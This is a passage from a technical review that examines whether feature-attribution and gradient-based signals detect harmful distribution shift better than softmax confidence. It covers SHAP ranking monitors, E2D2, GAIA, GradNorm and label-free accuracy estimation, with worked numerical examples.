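Zafar and colleagues ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value before and after the corruption and compared the tops of the two lists. *Overlap* is the number of features that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either, so replacing one of the top five features gives 4/6, or 67%. *Rank agreement* is the share of positions that hold the same feature in both lists. The table gives some of their results for the top five features, with the model's AUC on a scale from 0 to 100.

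| Data and noise | Model | AUC before | AUC after | Overlap | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, Gaussian | Random forest | 87.00 | 86.99 | 100% | 100% |
| Spending, uniform | XGBoost | 85.43 | 79.47 | 100% | 100% |
| Synthetic, Gaussian | Random forest | 94.71 | 84.55 | 100% | 100% |
| Synthetic, uniform | Random forest | 94.71 | 90.79 | 67% | 80% |
| Crime, uniform | XGBoost | 89.35 | 81.40 | 67% | 20% |
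| German Credit, uniform | XGBoost | 71.98 | 67.93 | 67% | 20% |

In the first row, the noise barely affected the random forest's performance, and neither the SHAP ranking nor the average SHAP values of its top five features changed. A classifier trained on the raw inputs flagged every batch of this data. Monitoring the attributions avoided these false alarms, but so did estimating performance from the model's confidence.

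Explanation shift detection clearly missed the drops in the next two rows. XGBoost lost 6 points of AUC on the spending data and the random forest lost 10 on the synthetic data, but each model's top five features stayed in the same order. Extending the list to ten features helps a little, because one of the random forest's top ten changes. The confidence-based monitor raised an alarm on the synthetic data.

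A change in ranking is a poor guide to damage, even for a single model. In the two synthetic rows, Gaussian noise did more than twice as much damage as uniform noise, but only uniform noise changed the top five.

The same is true of the results as a whole. Zafar and colleagues report 22 combinations of data, noise and model. Five of these shifts were harmful, if we count a loss of more than 5 points of AUC as harmful. The top five changed in membership or order in 3 of the 5 harmful cases (60%) and in 10 of the 17 benign ones (59%). On this evidence, a change in the ranking is almost no help in telling whether a shift was harmful.

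This count is rough because the two models share the same data and there are only 5 harmful cases. Some of the reported figures must also be wrong. Rank agreement among five features has to be a multiple of 20%, but one entry is 33%. Another entry combines full overlap with 80% agreement, which is impossible because a feature can't change places without displacing another. If the ranking in that case had stayed the same, the second figure would be 9 of 17.

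Only one of the shifts was natural. Zafar and colleagues trained models on spending data from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. The random forest's AUC fell from 85.90 to 84.54 with no change in its top five features. XGBoost's AUC fell from 85.55 to 82.90, and only 40% of the positions in its top five features stayed the same.

FMMO also trains one decision tree to imitate the model before the shift and another to imitate it after, then compares the two trees' most important features. Zafar and colleagues recommend this check because it is more sensitive than SHAP rankings. On the spending data with Gaussian noise, only a quarter of the trees' top features overlapped, although the random forest performed as well as before. Single trees often change a lot when their training data changes slightly, so some of this sensitivity may be random variation.

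FMMO raised an alert in all 22 cases, including one where the AUC didn't change. Zafar and colleagues didn't test it on unchanged data, so its false alarm rate in ordinary use is unknown. They acknowledge that false alerts could wear operators out and that this needs testing.

### Noise in a worked example

An explanation shift detector might still have worked on the noisy data where FMMO missed. FMMO compares rankings of average attributions, while Mougan and colleagues' detector compares the whole distribution of attributions.

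The noise that Zafar and colleagues describe as covariate shift also changes the relation between inputs and labels, because they added it to the features after the labels were fixed. If a 40-year-old's recorded age includes a random error, it predicts that person's outcome less well than their true age would.

Suppose a model's log-odds are 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal features, and its probabilities are exactly right. Adding standard normal noise to both features has the following effects.

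| | Before noise | After noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution to feature 1 | 1.60 | 2.26 |
| Mean absolute attribution to feature 2 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| Average MSP | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 69% |

Both attributions grow by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. Average confidence rises while accuracy falls by 11 points, so a monitor that only flags falling confidence would also miss the problem.

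Tests on whole distributions do better. The gap in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is 0.08 for each attribution and 0.17 for MSP, so the test needs only about a quarter as many rows with MSP. The noise spreads each attribution in both directions. MSP depends only on the size of the log-odds, so changes in both directions add up.

A flexible classifier trained on both attributions together could do even better, because the total variation distance is 0.25 for the pair of attributions and 0.17 for MSP. But the logistic regression that Mougan and colleagues usually use as their detector would have an AUC of 0.5, because the noise doesn't change the average of either attribution. So in this example, a simple test on confidence detects a harmful shift that the standard explanation shift detector misses.

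### False positives in COMPAS

Zafar and colleagues also found harm that a ranking of features did not reveal. They added noise to the age and race features in COMPAS data and recorded the random forest's false positive rate for a protected group and a privileged group. A false positive here is a person the model wrongly labels as likely to reoffend.

| | No noise | Weak noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
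| False positives, protected group | 37.84% | 44.50% | 70.39% |
| False positives, privileged group | 10.17% | 13.23% | 36.17% |
| Accuracy, protected group | 63.93% | 63.06% | 59.78% |
| Accuracy, privileged group | 67.98% | 67.70% | 63.63% |

Under strong noise, the false positive rate rose by 33 percentage points for the protected group and 26 for the privileged group, while accuracy fell by about 4 points in each group. This shift would count as benign if the tolerance on the overall error rate were 5 points. An operator who cares about false positives therefore has to define harm using a loss that includes false positives.

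Age was not among the top five features by SHAP value before or after the shift. Zafar and colleagues conclude that an auditor who relied on stable SHAP explanations would approve a model that had become discriminatory. They don't make clear which of their ranking comparisons belongs to this experiment, so the main evidence that the explanations were stable is that age is missing from both top-five lists.

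The full distribution of attributions would have shown the change clearly. False positives almost doubled but accuracy fell only slightly, so the model must also have correctly identified many more of the people who did reoffend. It therefore labeled far more people overall as likely to reoffend. If half of the protected group actually reoffended, the figures imply that the share given this label rose by about 28 percentage points.

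A prediction shift is always also an explanation shift, so an explanation shift detector would very probably have raised an alarm. So would a simple count of positive predictions. Neither would have shown that the protected group suffered more. Showing this requires data on group membership and, to compare false positive rates, correct labels.

### SHAP scores in cybersecurity

Other researchers have used attributions to monitor tabular data outside finance and justice. Zafar and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Duckworth and colleagues tracked how the influence of features changed in a model of emergency department admissions during COVID-19. In cybersecurity, where attackers keep changing their methods, researchers have developed drift scores based on SHAP.

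*Explainable Artificial Intelligence-Based Model Drift Detection Applicable to Unsupervised Environments* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) scores inputs one at a time. The paper's model recognizes web addresses that malware generates automatically. An analyst uses SHAP plots to choose the most important features, and the method then measures the Mahalanobis distance between each new address's SHAP values and the reference data. This distance accounts for how much the values normally vary and how they are correlated.

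SHAP values have a practical advantage over raw features because they share the same scale and give more weight to features that matter more to the model. When Lee and colleagues tested the model on new types of malicious address, over 90% of these addresses exceeded the alarm threshold. That figure is only impressive if few familiar addresses also exceed the threshold, and it doesn't show whether a detector based on the model's confidence would have done as well.

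In *E2D2*, Nugraha and Bauschert compared attribution scores directly with other drift detectors on five network traffic datasets. Their model is an autoencoder trained on normal traffic, and it flags connections with a large reconstruction error as possible attacks. It has no classes and therefore no softmax probabilities, so the attributions explain the reconstruction error.

E2D2 divides the traffic into overlapping windows of 500 samples. For each of 20 features, it compares the median attribution in the window with the median in the first five windows, and divides the difference by the feature's normal variation. The score is either the average of the five largest results or the single largest, and E2D2 raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

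Nugraha and Bauschert simulated four kinds of drift, including a gradual change in infrastructure and a sudden attack. The table shows the average results. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of drifted windows that the method caught.

| Method | AUC | F1 | False alarms per 100 unchanged windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2D2, best version | 0.857 | 0.802 | 45.3 |
| E2D2, best version with alarm filter | 0.857 | 0.848 | 29.6 |
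| SHAP with Mahalanobis distance | 0.895 | 0.810 | 29.7 |
| PCA-based change detection | 0.951 | 0.868 | 25.1 |
| KL divergence | 0.929 | 0.801 | 23.3 |
| ADWIN | 0.869 | 0.706 | 53.7 |

PCA-based change detection, which looks for changes in the input distribution and does not use the model, had the best AUC and F1. Both attribution-based methods had a lower AUC than PCA-based detection and KL divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. ADWIN is the closest method here to a confidence monitor because it usually monitors a single number, such as the anomaly score. Its AUC was about the same as E2D2's, but it raised more false alarms.

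E2D2 had several advantages in this comparison and still had the lowest AUC. Nugraha and Bauschert chose the best of 48 versions by testing them on the same traffic they used for the final comparison. They also used that traffic to choose the settings of E2D2's alarm filter, which requires three high scores in a row. The filter raised E2D2's F1 from 0.802 to 0.848, and a similar filter might also have helped the other methods.

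In an earlier test with default settings, E2D2 had an AUC of 0.961 for an abrupt change in normal traffic but only 0.773 for a change in attackers' behavior. The second change affected only the attacks, which made up 20% of the traffic, so most of each window stayed the same. Monitoring only the suspicious samples worked worst of the three options that Nugraha and Bauschert tried. It leaves fewer samples in each window, and the drift itself changes which samples look suspicious.

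Their evaluation counts an alarm as correct if the window contains drift, whether or not the model has become worse at detecting attacks. Like the census experiment, it therefore measures sensitivity to shift rather than to declines in model performance.

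## Do attribution signals beat softmax and energy scores on images?

In tests published in 2023, a score built from attribution gradients beat MSP and energy by a wide margin on standard image benchmarks. But much of the gain seems to come from the network's activations and its outputs for all classes, rather than from an explanation of its prediction. The benchmarks also test only one kind of shift, in which images come from classes the classifier never learned.

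### Turning gradients into a score

Exact Shapley values take too much computation for images with thousands of pixels, so many image methods use gradients instead. A convolutional network turns an image into *feature maps*, which are grids of numbers showing where a learned pattern occurs. Each layer has many of these maps, called channels. The *attribution gradient* of one number in a map is the rate at which a class's logit changes with that number.

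Unlike Shapley values, these gradients don't have to add up to the prediction, so the earlier proof doesn't show that they contain at least as much evidence of a shift as confidence does.

In *GAIA*, Chen and colleagues (2023) noticed that gradient-based heatmaps usually highlight the object in a photo from a known class but look messy when the class is unknown. Their method, also called GAIA, has two versions. Both turn this messiness into a score for a single image, without retraining or examples of unfamiliar images.

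GAIA-Z counts gradients that are not zero:

1. Run the network on the image and find the predicted class.
2. Compute the gradient of that class's logit with respect to every number in the chosen feature maps.
3. For each channel, calculate the share of gradients that are not zero.
4. Square these shares, add them up over all channels and layers, and take the square root.

A high score indicates an unfamiliar image. Suppose a layer has two channels with four positions each. If the first channel has one non-zero gradient and the second has none, the shares of non-zero gradients are 0.25 and 0, and the score is 0.25. If the first has three and the second has two, the shares are 0.75 and 0.5, and the score is 0.90.

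Chen and colleagues justify the count by proving that a feature whose gradient is always zero gets an attribution of zero. They observed that unfamiliar images produce fewer zeros in their networks, but the proof doesn't establish this.

GAIA-A uses the average gradient in each channel. Grad-CAM, a popular method for drawing heatmaps, uses the same averages to decide how much weight each channel gets. Chen and colleagues found that unfamiliar images produce more extreme averages. The full version of GAIA-A splits the gradient into two parts:

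channel score = |average inner gradient| / √|average output gradient|.

The inner gradient measures how strongly the network's last feature map responds to the channel. The output gradient measures how strongly the sum of all classes' log-probabilities responds to the last feature map. The inner gradient tends to be larger for unfamiliar images and the output gradient smaller, so dividing one by the other widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. GAIA-A then combines the channel scores the same way GAIA-Z does.

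### Results on small and large images

Chen and colleagues tested both versions on a ResNet-34 network trained on CIFAR-10 and on a larger network trained on ImageNet. They took the unfamiliar images from five other datasets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. One competing method was ASH, which simplifies the activations in a late layer and uses no attributions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | ImageNet, FPR95 | ImageNet, AUROC |
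|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 50.58% | 0.895 | 76.96% | 0.793 |
| Energy | 39.79% | 0.922 | 71.03% | 0.827 |
| GAIA-Z | 3.26% | 0.993 | 52.92% | 0.869 |
| GAIA-A | 12.73% | 0.975 | 37.42% | 0.919 |
| ASH | 26.36% | 0.944 | 32.18% | 0.934 |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 photos show unknown classes, and each method's threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar photos. Based on the ImageNet figures, MSP would flag about 23 of the 100 unknown photos, energy 29, GAIA-A 63 and ASH 68. Each method would also wrongly flag about 45 of the 900 familiar photos.

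GAIA-Z did extremely well on CIFAR-10, but its lead depended on the network and the images. On a different network, WideResNet-40, its FPR95 averaged 17.96%, compared with 40.07% for energy. It did worse than energy on one of the five collections, TinyImageNet, whose small photos of objects look more like CIFAR-10 images than photos of house numbers or textures do. GAIA-Z accepted 53% of the unfamiliar images there, and energy accepted 42%. When the same type of network was trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures for TinyImageNet were 87% and 77%.

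On ImageNet, GAIA-A lost to two methods that don't use attributions, ASH and RankFeat. RankFeat, which removes the dominant pattern from the network's features, won only narrowly, with an FPR95 of 36.80% against 37.42%. Chen and colleagues object that ASH is sensitive to its settings, which must be tuned, whereas GAIA has none. But GAIA does require a choice of layers. Chen and colleagues used only the last block of layers for ImageNet, and in their own comparison, using all the blocks raised GAIA-A's FPR95 to 42.38% and GAIA-Z's to 63.28%.

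Small gaps like the one between RankFeat and GAIA-A don't mean much, because implementation details can change scores by more than that. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports that one standard method scored 1.3 to 1.5 points below its published result because the reimplementation calculated its class templates from a different part of the data. The paper also chooses settings for four competing methods on the test images themselves, which gives those methods an advantage, so that bad settings can't be the reason if they score lower.

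GAIA's lead would also matter less to an operator who monitors batches. Suppose a monitor compares 1,000 new photos with 1,000 reference photos, with its alarm threshold set so that chance alone would trigger it one time in twenty. If it tests whether the new scores rank higher overall, unknown classes would have to make up about 7% of the batch to reach the alarm threshold with MSP and 5% with GAIA-A, based on the ImageNet AUROCs. If it instead counts the photos that exceed the FPR95 threshold, the figures are about 9% with MSP and 3% with GAIA-A.

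### How much comes from explaining the prediction?

Chen and colleagues also tested a simpler version of GAIA-A that uses only the gradients of the predicted class, as an ordinary heatmap does. Its average FPR95 on ImageNet was 70.99%, almost the same as energy's 71.03%. The averages were this close only because of the results on one type of image.

| Unfamiliar images, FPR95 | Energy | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A, predicted class only | Full GAIA-A |
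|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 64.91% | 65.09% | 74.44% | 29.47% |
| SUN (scenes) | 65.33% | 64.23% | 77.30% | 31.24% |
| Places (scenes) | 73.02% | 71.02% | 82.07% | 48.55% |
| Textures | 80.87% | 11.32% | 50.14% | 40.41% |
| Average | 71.03% | 52.92% | 70.99% | 37.42% |

The predicted-class version scored 9 to 12 points below energy on three of the four collections but beat it on textures. Its average AUROC was 0.781, below energy's 0.827 and slightly below MSP's 0.793.

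So GAIA-A's advantage on ImageNet comes from the two parts that replaced the predicted class's gradient. Used alone, the output part had an FPR95 of 67.02% and the inner part 56.72%. Dividing one by the other lowered the FPR95 to 37.42%. Neither part explains why the network chose its answer, because the output part treats all classes alike and the inner part doesn't involve any class. But the experiment changed several things at once and didn't test, for example, whether the predicted class's output gradient would work just as well in the division.

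GAIA-Z uses the gradients of the predicted class, and its results on CIFAR-10 are the best evidence that explaining the prediction helps detect out-of-distribution images. On ImageNet, however, its results were within about 2 points of the energy score's on every dataset except textures.

GAIA-Z may also depend little on the predicted class. In a ReLU network, the gradient for an activation is normally zero because every path from it to the output passes through a unit that is switched off. The same units are off whichever class's logit we differentiate. The class determines only which last-layer weights are used, and these are hardly ever exactly zero, so GAIA-Z should count almost the same number of zero gradients for "cat" as for "truck". If so, it measures how much of the network the image activates, which makes it more like the activation-based methods than its name suggests.

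An explanation of one class leaves out what the network computed for the others, as in the earlier example of two people with identical attributions. An older method, described by Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) in *Identifying Untrustworthy Predictions in Neural Networks by Geometric Gradient Analysis*, tries to use this missing information directly. It computes a separate map for every class, showing for each pixel whether brightening it would increase or decrease the loss for that class, and then measures how similar the maps are.

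When a network correctly recognizes a handwritten 7, the map for 7 tends to point in the opposite direction to the maps for the other nine digits, which resemble one another. For an unfamiliar image, the maps for the classes the network didn't predict are less alike. Schwinn and colleagues summarize these similarities in ten statistics and give them to an anomaly detector trained on correctly classified images. They describe the method as highly competitive with earlier ones. It needs one gradient calculation per class, so it would be slow for a network with 1,000 classes.

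### The dispute over GradNorm

*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) proposed GradNorm to detect unfamiliar images. GradNorm isn't an attribution method, because it uses gradients with respect to the network's weights rather than its features. But a similar question came up earlier about whether gradients are what makes it work, and if they aren't, the success of other gradient scores needs a closer look too.

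GradNorm uses KL divergence to measure how far the softmax probabilities are from a uniform distribution. It calculates the gradient of this divergence with respect to the last layer's weights and sums the absolute values. In-distribution images should have a higher total.

The calculation simplifies a great deal. Let h₁, …, h_m be the features that enter the last layer, and p₁, …, p_C the probabilities of the C classes. The derivative of the divergence with respect to the logit of class j is

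p_j − 1/C.

The weight that connects feature i to class j affects only that logit, in proportion to h_i, so its gradient is h_i(p_j − 1/C). Adding up the absolute values over all features and classes gives

GradNorm = (Σ |h_i|) × (Σ |p_j − 1/C|).

The first factor in GradNorm is the total size of the features. The second depends only on the softmax probabilities and measures how uneven they are. For the three-class example with probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, the second factor is 1.02. If the total size of the features is 3, GradNorm is 3.06. An image with the same probabilities and features half as large would get 1.53. With only two classes, the second factor is 2 × MSP − 1, so it ranks inputs in the same order as MSP.

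Huang and colleagues derived this formula themselves and presented it as a strength because it combines two sources of information. On ImageNet, the feature factor alone had an FPR95 of 71.00% and the output factor 73.18%, but their product had 54.70%. Using only the predicted class made the results much worse, raising the FPR95 on the SUN scenes by 48 points. Like GAIA-A, the method needed the outputs for all classes.

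Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, draw the opposite conclusion from the formula. Both factors are available after an ordinary prediction, so nobody needs to compute a gradient. To test whether their product is a good score, they compared it with other scores on six pairs of small-image datasets and on the same ImageNet benchmark.

| Score | Requires gradients? | Small images, AUROC | ImageNet, AUROC |
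|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | No | 0.932 | 0.792 |
| Energy | No | 0.910 | 0.827 |
| GradNorm's output factor | No | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| Feature size × energy | No | 0.896 | 0.879 |
| GradNorm | Not necessarily | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| ExGrad | Not necessarily | 0.925 | 0.694 |

On small images, multiplying by the feature size made GradNorm worse than its output factor alone. On ImageNet the multiplication helped, but it helped the energy score even more, and feature size times energy beat GradNorm on all four collections. ExGrad, a different gradient score that Igoe and colleagues designed for the comparison, did well on small images but worse than MSP on ImageNet, so using gradients doesn't guarantee a good result.

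Igoe and colleagues also tested a popular explanation of why gradients should work, which is that a network would have to change a lot to learn an unfamiliar image, mainly in the earlier layers that extract features. If so, a score based on all the layers should beat one based on the last layer. To give the theory a fair chance, they designed a score that measures the gradients for the new image together with one training image from each class, so that the network can't fit the new image without also fitting the training images. The score did worse with all the layers (AUROC 0.787) than with only the last (0.925). Huang and colleagues had also found that GradNorm worked best with the last layer alone.

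Igoe and colleagues make a strong case that GradNorm doesn't need gradients, because the formula is exact, but they don't claim that gradients can never add anything. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* that GradNorm and similar methods use only the size of the gradient and waste the information in its direction.

A modern network has millions of weights, so its gradient has too many numbers to compare directly. Wu and colleagues therefore reduce it to a few directions that matter most for the training data, which can be found with little computation from the average gradient for each class. They then apply existing scores, such as energy or the distance to the nearest training examples, to the reduced gradients. They report an average FPR95 on ImageNet 11 points below the best competing method. This suggests that gradients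 can be useful, but these are taken with respect to the weights, so they don't measure how much each input feature contributed to the prediction.

The output part of GAIA-A is open to the same objection as GradNorm. It starts from the sum of the log-probabilities of all classes, and the derivative of that sum with respect to the logit of class j is 1 − C × p_j. This is the same derivative as in GradNorm, apart from a constant factor. In a network where the last feature map leads straight to averaging and a linear layer, the output part therefore depends only on the softmax probabilities and fixed weights, which makes it an indirect measure of confidence.

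The inner part doesn't simplify like this, because it depends on how the earlier layers respond to the image. It also did better on its own than the output part. So GAIA-A may well use information that GradNorm doesn't. But Chen and colleagues compared it with GradNorm and ExGrad, not with the gradient-free scores that Igoe and colleagues recommend. The best of those had an AUROC of 0.917 on the same ImageNet benchmark, nearly equal to GAIA-A's 0.919. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is inflated, because they chose how to measure the feature size by looking at the test results.

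### Heatmaps from a trained decoder

Hornauer and Belagiannis (2022), in *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a second network, the decoder, to produce a heatmap from the classifier's last-layer features and predicted class. The decoder learns to produce a blank map for familiar images. For each image in a collection of unfamiliar ones, it learns to show the difference between that image and the most similar training image with the same predicted class. The score for a new image is the average strength of its map.

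With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the decoder method had an average FPR95 of 15.37%, compared with 37.97% for energy and 55.21% for MSP. But the decoder had trained on 10,000 unfamiliar images, while the other two methods had seen none. With fewer of these images, its performance fell considerably on one of the two types of network. The result is therefore closer to evidence for outlier exposure than for attributions. The map also isn't a feature attribution in the usual sense, since it shows how an image differs from the training data rather than what contributed to the prediction.

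Like MSP and energy, the decoder can't recover information that the classifier's last layer has lost. But the good result on CIFAR-10 suggests that the last layer often contains evidence that MSP and energy don't use, and that a detector trained on examples can find it.

Hornauer and Belagiannis also brightened photos of known classes or reduced their contrast. The heatmaps became stronger as the changes grew, and in one photo of a horse the heatmap marked most of the image as unfamiliar, except for the head. Hornauer and Belagiannis count all these altered photos as OOD because, they argue, the important features become hard to recognize. An operator would want to know when the classifier stops recognizing the horse, since by the standard of harmful shift any earlier alarm would be false.

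### Vision transformers and text

All the GAIA results above come from convolutional networks. Many newer image classifiers are *vision transformers*, which divide an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to set how much each patch affects the others. Chen and colleagues report that GAIA does worse on them. They blame the way transformers encode position, which makes attribution harder, and suggest looking for abnormal patterns in the attention instead.

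GAIA-Z has a more basic problem with these models. It needs gradients that are exactly zero, which ReLU units produce whenever they are off. Vision transformers usually use GELU, a smoother function whose gradient is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every gradient would count as non-zero whether or not the image was familiar. Most large language models also use smooth functions, so the count wouldn't transfer to them either. An operator could count gradients below a small threshold instead, but GAIA would then lose the advantage of having nothing to tune.

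Researchers are still developing better attribution methods for vision transformers. *DAVE* (2026), for example, proposes one that breaks down the model's gradients. The paper tests whether the resulting maps fall on the object in an ImageNet photo, and how the predicted probability changes as pixels are removed in order of importance. A method could do well on both tests and still be a poor OOD detector, because they use familiar images and don't measure whether the maps look different for unfamiliar ones.

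For text, *AEyeDE* (2026) uses attention-based attribution maps to detect AI-generated writing. In one test on machine translations from Arabic to English, a classifier trained only on the maps had an F1 score 3.6 points higher than one trained on the text. So the maps can contain a usable signal. But the classifier learned from labelled examples of both human and machine writing, whereas an OOD detector normally has no examples of what it must detect.

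### Images the classifier cannot name

The benchmarks behind these comparisons use images whose true class isn't among the classifier's options, so any answer it gives is wrong. If a classifier is 95% accurate on familiar images and 10% of a batch comes from unknown classes, its error rate rises from 5% to 14.5%. Detecting the shift on these benchmarks is therefore the same task as detecting the harm to accuracy, because every unfamiliar image is also an error.

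That isn't true of an income model that moves to another state, where most predictions may still be correct. Huang and colleagues state that GradNorm is for inputs on which the model should make no prediction, not for covariate shift, where the model should keep working. A low FPR95 on ImageNet is therefore little evidence that a score would detect a gradual change in lighting, cameras or patients, or that it would be unaffected by harmless changes.

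The scores are also several years old, and the best ones come from the people who proposed the methods. Other researchers have since included GAIA in their comparisons. *GradPCA* (2025) compares a new detector with both versions of GAIA. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) includes GAIA-A and GradNorm in a study of 40 methods, and some of its tests are closer to the shifts an operator would meet.

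In one of these tests, Anthony and colleagues trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign using only photos without ink marks or color charts, then tested the detectors on photos that had them. These lesions are still either malignant or benign, so this is a covariate shift, and they report that such artifacts make the classifier less accurate. They also added small squares to chest X-rays, and used photos of metal nuts and pills with ink on them.

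Most methods were better at detecting artifacts that resembled the part of the image the classifier relies on. For example, skin lesions are reddish, and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance in the network's features had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. The pattern remained when Anthony and colleagues digitally recolored the charts in the photos, so differences between the photos containing each color don't explain it.

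On average, color affected detectors based on the network's inner features more than those based on its output or last layer. Anthony and colleagues call the second group "confidence-based" and include GAIA-A and GradNorm in it, along with MSP and deep ensembles. This fits the formulas for GAIA-A and GradNorm, which both rely partly on the softmax probabilities.

This result calls for caution in using such a score to look for harmful shift. If a detector reacts more strongly to red ink than to black, but red ink doesn't cause more classification errors, the detector is responding to something other than those errors.

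## Does an alarm mean that accuracy has fallen?

An alarm from either kind of detector means that the new inputs differ from the reference data. Whether the model now makes more mistakes also depends on the correct answers, which no detector can infer from unlabeled inputs without assuming something about the shift.

### Same inputs, different answers

Suppose the small income model's probabilities are exactly right in the reference data, where it classifies 80% of applicants correctly. Education and working hours then become correlated, so full-time graduates rise from 25% to 40% of applicants. In world A, each kind of applicant is as likely to have a high income as before. In world B, graduate pay has also fallen, and only 30% of full-time graduates have a high income.

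| | Share of new data | Model's prediction | High earners, world A | High earners, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, full-time | 40% | 0.80 | 80% | 30% |
| Degree, part-time | 10% | 0.20 | 20% | 20% |
| No degree, full-time | 10% | 0.30 | 30% | 30% |
| No degree, part-time | 40% | 0.10 | 10% | 10% |
| Model's accuracy | | | 83% | 63% |

The inputs, predictions, confidence scores and attributions are the same in both worlds, so any detector that works without labels will raise an alarm equally often in both. If it has a 90% chance of detecting the harmful shift in world B, it also has a 90% chance of raising a false alarm in world A, where accuracy has gone up.

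Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, unless we restrict which classifiers we consider, we can work out accuracy on new data only if the old labelled data and the new inputs together determine P(Y | X) in the new data.

The reason is that anyone who could estimate the accuracy of every classifier could use those estimates to recover the answers. Suppose a second model differs from the first only in predicting a low income for full-time graduates. Its accuracy in world A is 59%, 24 points below the first model's. That gap equals 0.40 × (2p − 1), where p is the share of full-time graduates with a high income, so p is 0.80. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best predictor for the new data. Ben-David and colleagues had already shown in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010)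 that finding that predictor requires further assumptions.

Even knowing that the shift is either covariate shift or *label shift* isn't enough to determine the error rate. Under label shift, the share of each correct answer changes, but the inputs that go with each answer keep the same distribution. Garg and colleagues show that the same new inputs can imply different error rates under the two types.

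Suppose 20% of a clinic's patients have flu, and 90% of those with flu and 10% of those without it have a fever. A model that diagnoses flu whenever there is a fever is wrong for 10% of patients. The share of patients with a fever then rises from 26% to 58%. If the cause is an epidemic, and 60% of patients now have flu, the model is still wrong for 10%. If the cause is that other doctors have started sending their feverish patients to the clinic, and a patient with a fever is as likely to have flu as before, the model is wrong for 19%. The share of patients with a fever is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to determine whether accuracy has fallen.

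Every label-free estimate of accuracy therefore needs an assumption. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), most methods assume that P(Y | X) stays the same. *Importance weighting*, for example, gives more weight to labelled reference rows of kinds that have become more common. In the income example, full-time graduates would get a weight of 40/25 = 1.6, and the estimated accuracy would be 83%, which is correct in world A but 20 points too high in world B.

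Other methods make different assumptions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the labels and a few features to shift together, and proves that accuracy can then be identified under certain conditions. An operator still can't confirm the assumption from unlabeled data alone.

### Concept shift without a change in the inputs

A pure concept shift leaves a fixed model's outputs and attributions unchanged, as in the earlier example of the self-employed, so neither method can detect it. Mougan and colleagues state this limit in their 2025 article, but an example in their 2022 workshop paper seems to contradict it.

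Suppose the old target is 3X₁ + X₂ and the new one is X₁ + 3X₂, where both features are independent and standard normal. A linear model trained on the old data and one trained on the new data have the same distribution of predictions but different attributions. The first feature's attribution has a standard deviation of 3 in the old model and 1 in the new one.

The comparison detects the concept shift only because the second model was trained on new labels. An operator with those labels could measure the old model's mean squared error directly and see that it has risen by 8. The 2025 article keeps a similar simulation but says that detecting concept shift this way requires labelled data.

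### How the claim for explanation shift narrowed

In the workshop paper, Mougan and colleagues claimed that explanation shift can be a better indicator of changes in predictive performance than measures of distribution shift. The evidence in the main text is a set of mathematical examples and two-sample tests on synthetic data, none of which compares the size of an explanation shift with the model's loss of accuracy. They acknowledged that no estimator could be best for every type of shift.

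By 2025, Mougan and colleagues had changed their claim from one about the model's performance to one about its behavior. They now say that explanation shift is a more sensitive indicator of changes in how the model interacts with the data. They list as a limitation that their method is "not able to predict the degradation of prediction performance".

Mougan Navarro's thesis, from the same month, treats the two problems in separate chapters. It uses the model's uncertainty, estimated by bootstrapping, as the indicator of performance deterioration, and it uses explanation methods to find the source of that uncertainty. The same kind of estimate tracked the size of a shift poorly in the experiments on synthetic and census data. The two results are compatible, because an estimate that tracks shift size poorly can still be a useful indicator of errors.

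### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated on the new data. The open-source monitoring library NannyML includes one such method, confidence-based performance estimation. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives its formulas. If the model gives an applicant a 0.9 probability of a high income and so predicts "high", the method counts 0.9 of a true positive and 0.1 of a false positive. If the probability is 0.3 and the model predicts "low", it counts 0.7 of a true negative and 0.3 of a false negative.

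For five applicants with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a decision threshold of 0.5, this gives:

| | Calculation | Estimated count |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 | 2.3 |
| False positives | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 | 0.7 |
| True negatives | 0.7 + 0.9 | 1.6 |
| False negatives | 0.3 + 0.1 | 0.4 |

The estimated accuracy is (2.3 + 1.6) / 5 = 78%. At this threshold, it equals the average MSP of the calibrated probabilities. The method can also estimate quantities that average confidence doesn't provide, such as the share of high earners the model finds, which here is 2.3 / 2.7 = 85%.

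A method calibrated on the reference data can still give a wrong estimate after a shift. For the lender whose accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.72 with no change in confidence, the method would estimate 0.88 before and after the shift.

Garg and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't need the probabilities to be correct, called average thresholded confidence (ATC):

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled reference data.
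2. Find the confidence threshold for which the share of reference inputs below it equals that error rate.
3. Estimate the error on new data as the share of new inputs below the same threshold.

Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of the reference data, and 20% of its confidence scores on that data are below 0.62. If 31% of the scores on new data are below 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 69%. This estimate assumes that the share of scores below 0.62 still matches the error rate on the new data.

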